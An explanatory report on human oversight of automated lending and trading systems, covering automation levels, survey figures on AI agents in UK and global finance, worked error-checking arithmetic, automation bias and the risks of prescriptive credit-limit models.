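# Human oversight of automated credit and trading systems

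## What is automated in lending and trading, and what can a person oversee?

Human oversight of automated credit and trading systems means supervising, correcting and stopping the systems that banks, lenders and trading firms use to grant loans and trade securities. Many of these systems predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Lenders began scoring applicants with statistical formulas in the mid-twentieth century, and most stock exchanges replaced their trading floors with computers in the decades that followed. Firms have since automated one step after another of what this report calls the pipeline: gathering data, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out.

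*Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a machine independently performing a function that a person used to perform. The definition applies to individual functions. For example, a bank can automate the collection of an applicant's records and leave the judgement to an employee, or automate the judgement and leave an employee to sign the contract. How much a person can still see or change depends on which functions are automated. The following examples, one from lending and one from trading, use invented figures.

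### One loan application

When an applicant asks an online lender for £10,000, the lender's software takes the details from the form, requests a file from a credit reference agency (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment) and, if the applicant agrees, reads several months of bank transactions. This takes seconds. An employee who opened the file at this point could notice that the agency had mixed up two people with the same name, and could have the record corrected. The mistake is much harder to spot after the software has turned the data into a score, because its only visible effect is a slightly worse score.

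Next, a model turns the data into an estimate, say a 6% chance that the applicant will default within a year. Nobody can check that figure against one applicant, who will either repay or default. An underwriter, the employee who judges loan applications, can check the inputs and often see some explanation of the result. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 81% of the firms that used AI applied some method of explanation. The most popular, feature importance, ranks the inputs by their general weight in the model. Shapley values, which 64% used, measure what each input contributes by considering all possible combinations of inputs. An underwriter might learn from these values that three recent applications for credit account for much of the 6%. The underwriter cannot tell from one file whether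 the model should give them that much weight.

Suppose the software then approves every applicant whose estimated risk of default is below 4%, refuses every applicant above 9%, and sends the rest to an underwriter. For an applicant at 6%, the underwriter may call, ask for a payslip, and override the system, which means replacing its decision with another. No person reviews an applicant at 3% or 12%. The managers who set the two thresholds control those decisions, and they can change the thresholds.

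Finally, the software either issues a contract and transfers the money or sends a refusal. After a refusal, there is still time for the applicant to complain and for the bank to review the decision, but money is harder to recover once it has left the bank.

### One trade

A pension fund manager decides to buy 500,000 shares in a British company. A single order of that size would push the price up, so the broker's software splits it into about 2,500 orders of roughly 200 shares each, one about every twelve seconds over the eight-and-a-half-hour London trading day.

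The software reads prices and orders from several exchanges, far faster than a person could. A trader sees a summary on a screen and can notice that a data feed has frozen or that two feeds differ, but cannot inspect each message. The software uses these data to forecast how many shares will change hands in the next few minutes and how far its own buying will move the price. The trader can compare the forecast with the day's trading so far and suspect that it is wrong. The software then picks the size, price, timing and venue of the next piece. This is algorithmic trading in the legal sense because a computer sets the details of an order with little or no human intervention. The piece goes to the exchange, where it may be matched in less than a thousandth of a second.

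A trader who dislikes a particular piece of an order will usually learn of it only after the purchase is complete. Twelve seconds would in principle be enough for a person to approve each piece, but the quoted price might no longer be available by then, and the same trader may have twenty other orders running. The trader can slow the algorithm down, tighten its price limit, or cancel whatever has not yet traded. Getting rid of shares already bought means selling them at whatever price the market offers.

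An underwriter can oversee an individual case, while a trader oversees a large order and the limits within which a machine handles its smaller parts. These two kinds of oversight require different information and powers.

### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each stage has its own level of automation, from none to full, so a system can be almost fully automatic at one stage and manual at the next. For selecting decisions, the paper uses a ten-point scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. The table paraphrases the scale and adds an example for each level.

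| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | An underwriter reads a paper file |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | A screen lists every way to place an order |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A screen shows the three cheapest ways |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A model recommends refusal, and an underwriter decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A trader clicks to release an order |
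| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | An order goes out after ten seconds unless a trader stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | An algorithm buys shares and reports each purchase |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | A lender's software approves loans and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own criteria call for it | Software sends an alert only for cases that it classes as unusual |
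| 10 | Acts with no regard to the person | A system that offers nobody a way to intervene |

The loan application has no single position on this scale. Software gathers and analyses the data with almost no human involvement. The decision is automated at level 7 or 8 for applicants below 4% and above 9%, depending on whether anyone receives a report, but at level 4 at most for the applicant at 6%. A lender could truthfully describe the same system as automated or as subject to human judgement. The share of applicants in the middle band would be more informative than either description.

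A person decided to buy 500,000 shares, perhaps with help from a research tool at level 3 or 4. Software then chose and executed each of the 2,500 smaller orders at level 7. The statement that humans make the trading decisions is therefore true only of the overall purchase.

Automating one stage also changes the work people do at the others. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so they judged a design mainly by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Twenty years earlier, the underwriter with the 6% case might have gathered the documents and formed a view of the applicant along the way. Now the file arrives complete, with a number on top, and the underwriter judges the applicant from data that a machine has chosen.

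More automation on the ten-level scale does not necessarily mean less human control. A trader who sets a firm price limit on an algorithm at level 7 may have more control over the outcome than one who clicks "approve" at level 5 on more orders than they can read.

### Models that describe, predict and choose

The stages say where in the pipeline a machine works. A second distinction concerns what its model produces.

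A descriptive model summarises what has happened. A lender uses one to see which groups of borrowers fell behind on payments last quarter, and a trading firm uses one to see its average cost of trading on each exchange. A predictive model estimates an outcome that is not yet known, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the number of shares that will trade in the next five minutes. A prescriptive model chooses an action to maximise a stated objective. It might set a customer's credit limit, or schedule the pension fund's purchase to minimise the cost of moving the price and the risk of waiting, taken together.

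The step from prediction to prescription is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that a lender earns 10% on a credit line if the customer repays and loses 70% of it if the customer defaults, and that a higher limit makes default more likely. If *L* is the limit and *p* the probability of default at that limit, the expected profit is

*L* × [(1 − *p*) × 0.10 − *p* × 0.70].

With a limit of £2,000 and a default probability of 4%, this comes to £136. At £5,000 and 6% it is £260, and at £10,000 and 12% it is only £40. A predictive model would output only the three probabilities, and a manager, or a rule that a manager wrote, would determine the limit. A prescriptive model returns the £5,000 limit itself. The manager then influences the decision through the formula, including what it leaves out, such as the harm that a default does to the customer.

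Predictive models therefore belong to the analysis stage and prescriptive models to the decision-selection stage. In practice the two overlap, because adding a fixed cut-off to a prediction also determines the decision. The lender's 4% and 9% cut-offs do this, but a committee can at least see and discuss them.

### Three positions for a person

A person can have one of three roles in relation to such a system. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. The underwriter with the referred application has this role, as does a trader who must release each order. It corresponds to level 5 or below on the ten-point scale. The arrangement is slow by design, and an underwriter who spends ten minutes on each file can read 48 in an eight-hour day.

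With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The trader who follows the pension fund's order on a screen is in this position, at level 6 or 7. So is a credit manager who reviews the previous day's automatic approvals each morning and can suspend the software, although the money has gone out by then. The person needs information about what the system is doing, a way to tell normal behaviour from abnormal, and a way to stop the system quickly enough to limit any harm.

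Other people set the system's goals and limits before it runs. They choose the cut-offs, the objective in the profit formula, the largest order an algorithm may send, and the cases that must go to a person. They may never see an individual decision, but their choices affect every decision, including those that no approver or watcher reviews. Most firms need people in more than one of these roles, and the same manager may fill two in a day.

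All three depend on people who actually check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### How far automation has gone

The best baseline for the United Kingdom is the 2024 survey, which 118 firms answered. According to the Bank of England, 55% of all AI use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making, and only 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank also gives a figure of 24% for semi-autonomous uses, which make a range of decisions alone but leave critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight, much like the lender with its middle band. The Bank's text says 24% "of those", which makes it a share of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. Some doubt remains because the subtitle of the accompanying chart refers to a percentage of firms.

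Operations and IT had the most use cases, about 22% of the total, compared with 11% for retail banking. The firms themselves rated 62% of their uses as low materiality, meaning of little consequence to the business. These percentages are shares of use cases, not of loans or trades.

The successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026 and asked about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown. Of 196 participating firms, 105 answered the full questionnaire, and 80% of those had deployed agents. The same share used them to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. About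 two firms (2%) had agents with broad autonomy, able to initiate and execute actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The 2% in 2024 counted AI use cases, while this 2% counts firms with a particular kind of agent, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed. Even where the questions match, as with the rise in firms using AI from 75% to 86%, Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. Participation was voluntary, as Berchem noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) while the survey was open. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones, so percentages of firms understate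 the importance of a few large institutions.

Firms remain cautious about using AI for the decisions that concern lenders and traders most. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of the full respondents used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. The 2,500 automatic orders described above are compatible with this caution, because a person chose the purchase and an execution algorithm that follows a program need not be an AI agent. Surveys of AI agents therefore measure how far firms let a newer kind of system choose what to do, and give little information about how much of trading is automatic.

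Other surveys found a smaller share of firms using agents than the 80% in the British one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026) found that 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI; 29% were running pilots and 23% had gone further. The full sample covered 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, or about four per jurisdiction, which is too few to draw conclusions about any one country. Only 352 were financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions); the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Fintechs reported more adoption than traditional institutions (57% against 45%), and their larger number raises the average a little. The 52% also covers every use of agents, and four of the five most common uses of AI in the industry were back-office functions. A more relevant figure for lending is the 54%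 of industry respondents that were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, although this involves analysing risk rather than making lending decisions.

A survey by Hong Kong's securities regulator in July and August 2026 found that 30% of institutions were using agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it. The uses included some trading-related activities. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* describes the sample as 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed affiliates, so the survey leaves out small firms.

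The figures that contrast most sharply with the British 2% come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. According to its count, reported by CIO Dive, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents by June 2026, and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules is autonomous in one sense, and 46% of the British respondents had such agents, but it has far less than the broad autonomy that the Bank and the FCA asked about. A figure for "autonomous" systems is of little use without knowing the stage, the level of autonomy, and what a person must still approve.

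The direction of change is clearer than the amount of automation. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, an inquiry into AI's longer-term effects on financial services, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In the terms above, people are moving from in the loop to on the loop, or to setting goals and limits. Firms' controls have not fully kept up. Lewis Silkin notes that human approval and review before deployment were widespread in the 2026 survey, while checks on running systems were much less common. Firms also knew less about the systems they bought. For AI they had built themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for AI from outside suppliers. Only around half of the full respondents reported ongoing monitoring, without which a person on the loop can see very little of what the system is doing.

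## Why would more automation call for more human oversight, and when would it not?

*Will AI make data science jobs obsolete in finance?* (CFA Institute, 2024) paraphrases Julia Bonafede, a co-founder of the investment firm Rosetta Analytics, as saying that the more a firm automates its systems and their testing, the more important it becomes for people to monitor them. In the direct quotation, she makes the weaker claim that without human oversight of the output, a firm is more likely to have trouble with the way its model develops over time. That is a reason to monitor any automated system, but it does not establish that the need grows with the degree of automation, and the article offers no data on the point.

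In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of industry respondents and 51% of AI vendors named the loss of human oversight as a top risk. The Centre also reports that software engineering is the financial industry's most mature use of AI, and that AI tools now write so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. If a bank uses such tools to write its loan software, the program that reads payslips could therefore contain a fault before anyone applies for a loan.

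Calling oversight "more important" can mean that each remaining check prevents more harm, or that a firm should spend more staff time on checking. The first can be true without the second. A lender with only one check left may have good reason to protect it and still need far fewer hours of checking than before.

### What a check is worth when few are left

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and a person or a machine misreads the applicant's income in 2,000 (2%) of them. A clerk, an underwriter and a manager check every file in turn, and each catches 70% of the errors that reach them. An error that one person misses is no harder for the next to spot. These figures are invented to illustrate the argument.

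| Independent checks | Errors left | Errors added by removing one check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 126 |
| 2 | 180 | 420 |
| 1 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 0 | 2,000 | – |

If *N* is the number of applications, *e* the error rate, *c* the share of errors that each check catches and *k* the number of checks, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)^*k* errors remain. Removing one of the *k* checks adds *N* × *e* × *c* × (1 − *c*)^(*k* − 1) errors. With *c* at 70%, each removal adds about 3.3 times as many errors as the one before it. The last reviewer catches more errors with the same skill, because all the errors that colleagues used to catch now reach that reviewer.

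A lender can lose a check by accident when it automates a task. A clerk employed to type in applicants' incomes could also notice when someone had entered a monthly salary as an annual one. When software takes over the typing, that check disappears too, but the lender's list of controls stays the same because the check was never on it.

### How errors spread

Automation can also carry an undetected error through to the final decision. For example, an applicant might earn £3,200 a month and pay £800 a month on existing debts. If the software reads the income as £2,300, the debts appear to take 35% of income instead of 25%. The model's risk estimate then rises above the lender's threshold, and the system refuses the application on grounds of affordability. Every step after the misreading is correct, so an employee who checks the arithmetic or the threshold will find nothing wrong. To find the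 mistake, someone has to check the income figure against the payslip.

Preparing data involves many choices of this kind. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes trials in which ten banks tested generative AI. To make their data consistent, banks converted amounts to a single currency and standardised terms, for example by replacing "credit line" and "credit facility" with "overdraft facility". Such a rule helps a model read thousands of documents, but it could also label a fixed-term loan as an overdraft, and every later step would then use the wrong label. To reduce the risk of overlooked errors and irrelevant content, some of the banks gathered their first training data by hand, which was slower.

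Missing data are harder still to notice. John Elder, who founded the consultancy Elder Research, gave the CFA Institute the example of a model whose data contain no shares in small companies. Nothing in the model's output would reveal the gap, but a person who knows the market can supply what the data leave out. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warns that biased outcomes generate new data that influence later decisions. For example, a lender that wrongly refuses a group of applicants never learns whether they would have repaid, so its next model has no data showing that the refusals were wrong.

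A fault in software also affects more people than one employee's mistake. The lender with 100,000 applications handles about 400 on each of 250 working days, or about 8,400 in a month of 21 working days. An underwriter who reviews 48 files a day and misunderstands a new type of payslip puts about 1,000 files at risk in that month, while software with the same misunderstanding puts all 8,400 at risk. If ten lenders buy the same program, an applicant wrongly refused by one may also be refused by the other nine. The Financial Stability Board raises a similar concern about markets, where firms that rely on common models or data may act alike and worsen a period of stress.

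When a program makes the same error in many credit files, the lender can correct the program once, search for every affected file and run them all again, provided that it has kept the original documents. The lender can't search for an underwriter's scattered mistakes in this way, so they are harder to repair. Automation also makes early detection more valuable, because the program repeats the error until someone corrects it.

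The faster a system acts, the more damage a fault can do before anyone reacts. At the lender, a fault that takes an hour to notice affects about 50 applications. The pension fund's algorithm, which places an order every twelve seconds, would buy 60,000 shares in the same hour. Trading firms run many such algorithms, some far faster, which is why their controls depend so heavily on automatic limits. If the error rate stays the same, halving the time it takes to notice a fault halves the damage, and a person who reacts too slowly prevents little of it.

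The last reason is that some mistakes are harder to reverse than others, regardless of the level of automation. An analyst can throw away a poor first draft of a credit report written by an AI tool, but if the tool sends money to the wrong borrower, the bank may have to go to court. The Financial Stability Board warns that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy an AI agent's unauthorised actions. A fully automatic system that produces internal drafts can therefore need less supervision than a half-automatic one that makes payments. The Board's final guidance, published in October 2026, also ties more intensive oversight to higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

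### When automation reduces the need

These reasons assume that the automated process makes about as many errors as the old one, but it may make far fewer. If the software misreads 0.2% of incomes instead of 2%, the lender starts with 200 errors, and a single check leaves 60, close to the 54 that the old process left after three checks.

Two checks that each caught 70% of errors let 9% through (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so to make up for losing them, automation must cut the error rate to 9% of its former level. This break-even rate is 0.18%. At that rate, the one remaining check catches 126 errors, as many as the third check caught in the old process. If the software does better still, more automation has reduced the need for human checking, because the lender loses less by dropping its only human check than it once lost by dropping one of three.

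Checking also costs more per error caught when errors are rarer. Reading 100,000 files at 48 a day takes about 2,080 working days. If the files contain 2,000 errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of them spends about a day and a half per error caught. If they contain 200, the reviewer spends about fifteen days. At £250 for a day of an underwriter's time, the lender's cost per error caught rises from roughly £370 to £3,700. Few lenders would pay £3,700 for their own benefit. A wrongly refused applicant might see it differently, since the applicant's loss does not appear in the lender's accounts.

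A lender can monitor a good system with less work. It could pick 2,000 files at random over the year and compare each with the original documents, which would take one employee about 42 days. The employee would expect to find four errors if the error rate were 0.2%, and forty if it were 2%. The sample would leave most individual mistakes uncorrected, but it would slowly show whether the software had become worse. A month's share of the sample is 168 files, which would contain three or four errors at the higher rate and most likely none at the lower one. A lender that wanted to know within days would have to sample more files or add an automatic alarm.

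Automation can also add checks. Few credit officers could watch every account for early signs that a small business is running short of cash, but the Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank that uses machine-learning models to look for them. In 2022 the bank identified more than 95% of the small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments. It contacted the flagged borrowers, and over 80% of them avoided default. The Board doesn't give a false-alarm rate or compare these borrowers with similar ones the bank didn't contact, so some of the 80% might have recovered without help.

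The case against more oversight depends on the 0.2% error rate being accurate and staying that way. Another bank in the Financial Stability Board's draft expected a new machine-learning model for its trading business to beat the existing one, but it did not do so consistently in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. An error rate also applies only to the version of the system and the task for which it was measured. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the final guidance that AI agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

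Two other things can undo the improvement. Faster decisions may attract more applicants. With 300,000 applications, a 0.2% error rate produces 600 errors, and one check leaves 180 of them. The errors may also fall on a few people. If all 60 errors that the reviewer misses concern 1,000 self-employed applicants with unusual documents, 6% of that group are affected, even though the system's overall record looks excellent. A random sample of 2,000 files would contain about twenty of these applicants, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

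### Checks that fail together

The table assumed that the three checks were independent, but real checks often are not. The underwriter and the manager may both look at the income on the screen, where the clerk's typing error looks like any other number. Each may also read less carefully, knowing that a colleague will look at the file too.

Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 errors can be seen only in the original payslips, which nobody opens. Each check working alone still catches 1,400 errors, so its measured performance remains 70%, but it catches 87.5% of the 1,600 visible errors and none of the others. One check still leaves 600 errors, while three checks leave about 403 instead of 54.

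If the reviewers' errors were independent, going from three checks to one would add 546 errors. Here it adds fewer than 200, because the second and third reviewers were mostly repeating the work of the first, so a lender would lose little by dropping them. The old process was also much less safe than it appeared, so the 54 errors it was assumed to make are the wrong benchmark for automation.

The lender would do better to replace a repeated check with one that uses different evidence. If an employee compared the incomes with the salary payments in applicants' bank accounts and caught 70% of all remaining errors, the number of errors would fall from 403 to about 121. Similarly, Dan Philps of Rothko Investment Strategies recommended to the CFA Institute comparing many sources of market data, finding out which is most accurate for which industry, and not relying on one vendor. The Financial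 Stability Board also considers comparing models most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods.

Automated tests can share a fault with the system they test. The banks in the Hong Kong trials typically divided a prepared dataset into three parts, for example 80% to train a model, 10% to choose between versions and 10% for a final test. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority explains that keeping the last part separate shows how well the model handles data it has not seen. However, the final test cannot reveal a mistake made while preparing the whole dataset. If the preparation software misread incomes in the same way throughout, the "correct" answers in the test would contain the same errors, and a model that reproduced them would score well. Bonafede's remark about automating the testing as well as the system makes most sense when applied to shared faults of this kind.

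Some checks can be automated. A program can compare payslips with bank deposits on all 100,000 applications without tiring. People are most useful when that comparison fails, for instance because an applicant was paid in cash or changed jobs last week, and when someone has to judge whether the program is comparing the right things. The case for human oversight is strongest where a person can add evidence that the machines do not have.

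### Whether people can supply the oversight

The weakest assumption in the calculation so far is that each reviewer catches 70% of errors regardless of how the rest of the process works. A greater need for oversight does not make people better at it, and automation can make them worse.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to automate their work, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators must still monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill. They also lack the up-to-date understanding of the process that they would have built up by controlling it, so when a fault occurs they need time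 to work out what is happening before they can act.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research which found that even a motivated person cannot watch for rare events for much longer than half an hour without losing attention. An automatic alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. She also pointed out that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems plausible. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

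At 48 files a day, the lender's underwriter comes across about one misread income every day if the software's error rate is 2%, and about one every two weeks if it is 0.2%. If the long gaps reduce the share of errors caught from 70% to 40%, the single check leaves 120 errors instead of 60, more than twice as many as the old process with three independent checks. The better software would still help a great deal, since the old error rate with the same inattentive reviewer would leave 1,200 errors, but it would no longer make up for the two lost checks.

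Bainbridge argued from earlier research and ran no experiment of her own. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested the trade-off in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it automated a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. The analysis covered how well people and machines performed together in routine operation, how well people performed when the automation failed, their workload, and their awareness of the situation.

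Routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, and workload fell, though less clearly. But when the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it performed worse and were less aware of what was going on. These losses were most likely when automation moved from helping people analyze information to helping them choose an action. In lending, that would be a move from software that presents an applicant's finances to software that recommends approval or refusal.

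The finding supports Bainbridge's argument, but automating past that line can still be worthwhile. If a system fails once in ten thousand cases, its benefits in the other 9,999 can outweigh the harm from a slower human response to the failure. The balance depends on how often failures occur and how much harm each one does. The 18 experiments also came from settings such as simulated flight and industrial control, where failures tend to be sudden and a person has to take over. An underwriter instead has to notice a wrong number that sets off no alarm, and experiments on credit reviewers give more direct evidence about that.

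Researchers disagree about whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), looked for it in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that year that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Wickens also helped develop the four-stage model on which the meta-analysis is based, so the two sides disagree partly about whether that model usefully describes complicated work. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect some loss of awareness when a machine starts to recommend decisions, but it gives no figure that a bank could use to predict how large that loss would be among its own staff.

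Employees lose skills over a longer period than a typical experiment covers, and the evidence from the financial industry consists mostly of concerns, with few measurements. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the Financial Stability Board's final report lists workforce deskilling as a risk of AI. A bank may notice the loss of skill only after the employees who learned to assess borrowers without the software have retired.

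### An approver who depends on a machine's facts

A case in the Financial Stability Board's June draft shows how the need for oversight and the ability to supply it can move in opposite directions. A medium-sized regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. The tool extracts figures from financial documents, writes an account of the borrower's credit and helps detect risks. A bank employee, the credit approver, still makes the decision. Preparing a preliminary credit proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes.

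The bank reported an accuracy of over 80% in extracting financial data, but the Board does not explain whether this is the share of individual figures or of whole documents extracted correctly. If each figure had an 80% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a proposal with ten figures would contain two errors on average, and only about one such proposal in nine would have none. Even at 95% per figure, four proposals in ten would contain at least one error. If the 80% refers to whole documents, about one in five would contain an error. In either case, the approver would need to check important figures against the borrower's accounts.

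Two other favourable results leave the main question open. Approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, but this measures usefulness, and a clear, well-organised account can be useful even if it contains a wrong number. The tool also matched manual review at identifying inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud across all test cases, but the Board does not say how many cases there were or what share of problems both methods missed. That share matters because two reviewers with equal scores add most to each other's work when they miss different problems.

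By the meta-analysis's distinction, the tool is mostly on the safer side, because it gathers and analyses information and leaves the decision to a person. Its written summary can still steer the approver by putting some facts first and omitting others, and an approver who has not read the borrower's accounts cannot tell what is missing. The analyst who once spent a day writing the proposal had to read those accounts, and might have noticed that a customer responsible for half of the sales had stopped paying. If the bank used the tool to replace that reading, it removed a check that it had probably never formally identified. The approver's role would then be more important than before, even though the approver would know less about the borrower.

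The time saved could lead to less checking of each proposal or more. In an eight-hour day, the tool could produce 32 proposals one after another, where an analyst produced fewer than one. If the bank sends all of them to the same approver, each gets 15 minutes, including the time to compare figures with the original documents. If the number of proposals stays the same, the bank saves most of a working day on each, and an hour of that would be enough for someone to open the accounts and check the figures on which the loan depends.

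## What changes when a model chooses the action instead of predicting the outcome?

The main difficulty in overseeing prescriptive models, which choose an action to maximise a stated objective, is that a reviewer can't observe what would have happened under a different action. A credit approver who doubts a figure in a loan proposal can look it up in the borrower's accounts, but no document shows whether a credit limit of $10,600 was right for a customer. The answer depends partly on what the customer would have done with a limit of $5,000, which the lender never offered.

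### How a prescriptive model works

A prescriptive model starts with an estimate of how each possible action affects the outcome, for example how the risk of default rises with the credit limit. An objective assigns each outcome a value, such as the lender's profit. Constraints rule out some actions, and an optimiser searches the rest for the one with the highest expected value. In trading, the model estimates how far each purchase will push up the price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution* (2026) describes a two-fold task, filling the whole order within a time window and getting the best result.

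Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, put this in mathematical form. If *x* is what the decision-maker knows about a case, *z* the action, *Y* the uncertain outcome and *c*(*z*; *Y*) the resulting cost, the best action is the *z* that minimises

E[*c*(*z*; *Y*) | *X* = *x*],

the average cost given what the decision-maker knows. A good forecast of *Y* is not enough to find it. A broker who expects 10,000 shares to trade in the next five minutes should place a smaller order if the true figure could be 2,000 than if it will almost certainly be close to 10,000. The method in the paper therefore gives each past case a weight that reflects its similarity to the present one, and picks the action with the lowest weighted average cost across them. The authors tried it on stock planning for a media distributor that ships about a billion units a year, and closed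 88% of the gap between a baseline plan and perfect foresight.

Stock levels are relatively easy to plan because demand for a film hardly depends on how many copies sit in the warehouse. A distributor that knows the demand can therefore work out what any other stock level would have cost. Prices are harder to choose because they change demand. Bertsimas and Kallus write the outcome of a decision *z* in such problems as *Y*(*z*), and note that the data contain only the outcomes of past decisions. Credit limits pose the same difficulty, since the limit affects how much a customer borrows and whether the customer can repay.

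Some recent systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, records the rewards and gradually favours the actions that brought the highest rewards. Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), two employees of Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, applied it to credit cards in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*. Their software repeatedly adjusts a customer's limit to maximise profit, using inputs such as the probability of default, revenue and loss. They describe the adoption of reinforcement learning in banking as limited. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) trained software to divide a large trade between orders that execute at once and orders that wait for a set price. The software outperformed standard strategies in simulated markets, where the other traders followed rules that the researchers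 had written.

### Why a forecast is easier to check

If a lender forecasts a 6% risk of default within a year for each of 1,000 customers at their current credit limits, a reviewer can check the forecast by counting the defaults. About 60 customers should default, so if 90 do, the forecast was probably too low.

Suppose a model raises the credit limits of all 1,000 customers from $5,000 to $10,000. The lender will see how many default at $10,000, but not how many would have defaulted at $5,000 in the same year. If few default, the increase might have been safe, or unemployment might have fallen. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) concludes more generally that an analyst can measure a prediction model's accuracy on data kept aside for testing, but cannot directly test a decision policy this way, because the data lack the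 outcomes of decisions nobody took.

### A credit limit twice as high as it should be

With the same 10% gain on repayment and 70% loss on default as in the earlier credit-line example, a lender's expected profit simplifies to

(0.10 − 0.8 × PD) × *L*,

where *L* is the limit in thousands of dollars and PD the probability of default. Let PD = 0.04 + *bL*, so that each extra $1,000 of credit adds *b* to a basic risk of 4%. Expected profit is then 0.068*L* − 0.8*bL*², which rises at first, peaks at *L* = 0.0425/*b*, and falls. The lender estimates from its records that *b* is 0.004. The true value is 0.008.

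| Limit | Default risk, estimated | Default risk, true | Profit, estimated | Profit, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.4% | 4.8% | $65 | $62 |
| $3,000 | 5.2% | 6.4% | $175 | $146 |
| $5,300 | 6.1% | 8.2% | $271 | $181 |
| $8,000 | 7.2% | 10.4% | $339 | $134 |
| $10,625 | 8.3% | 12.5% | $361 | $0 |

The optimiser picks a credit limit of about $10,600, with an expected profit of $361 per customer. The lender actually earns nothing at that limit, and would have earned $181 at half of it.

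Reviewers would have had little chance of noticing the error beforehand. If most of the lender's customers had limits near $1,000, the two values of *b* would imply 44 and 48 defaults per 1,000 customers, and random variation alone typically moves such a count by six or seven. The lender's model was almost right as a forecast for those customers, but the optimiser then used it at a limit more than ten times as high, where the same small error in *b* raises the default risk by over four percentage points.

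Card lenders often have data of this kind. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), American banks commonly start new customers on low limits and raise them as they learn more. Limits for subprime borrowers, those with low credit scores, average $2,700 after five years, up 285%, which implies a starting limit of about $700. Lenders must have few records of subprime borrowers who started with large limits. Borrowers who reach large limits have usually repaid well for years, so they may be a poor guide to how a new customer would handle the same amount.

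### Optimisers favour overestimates

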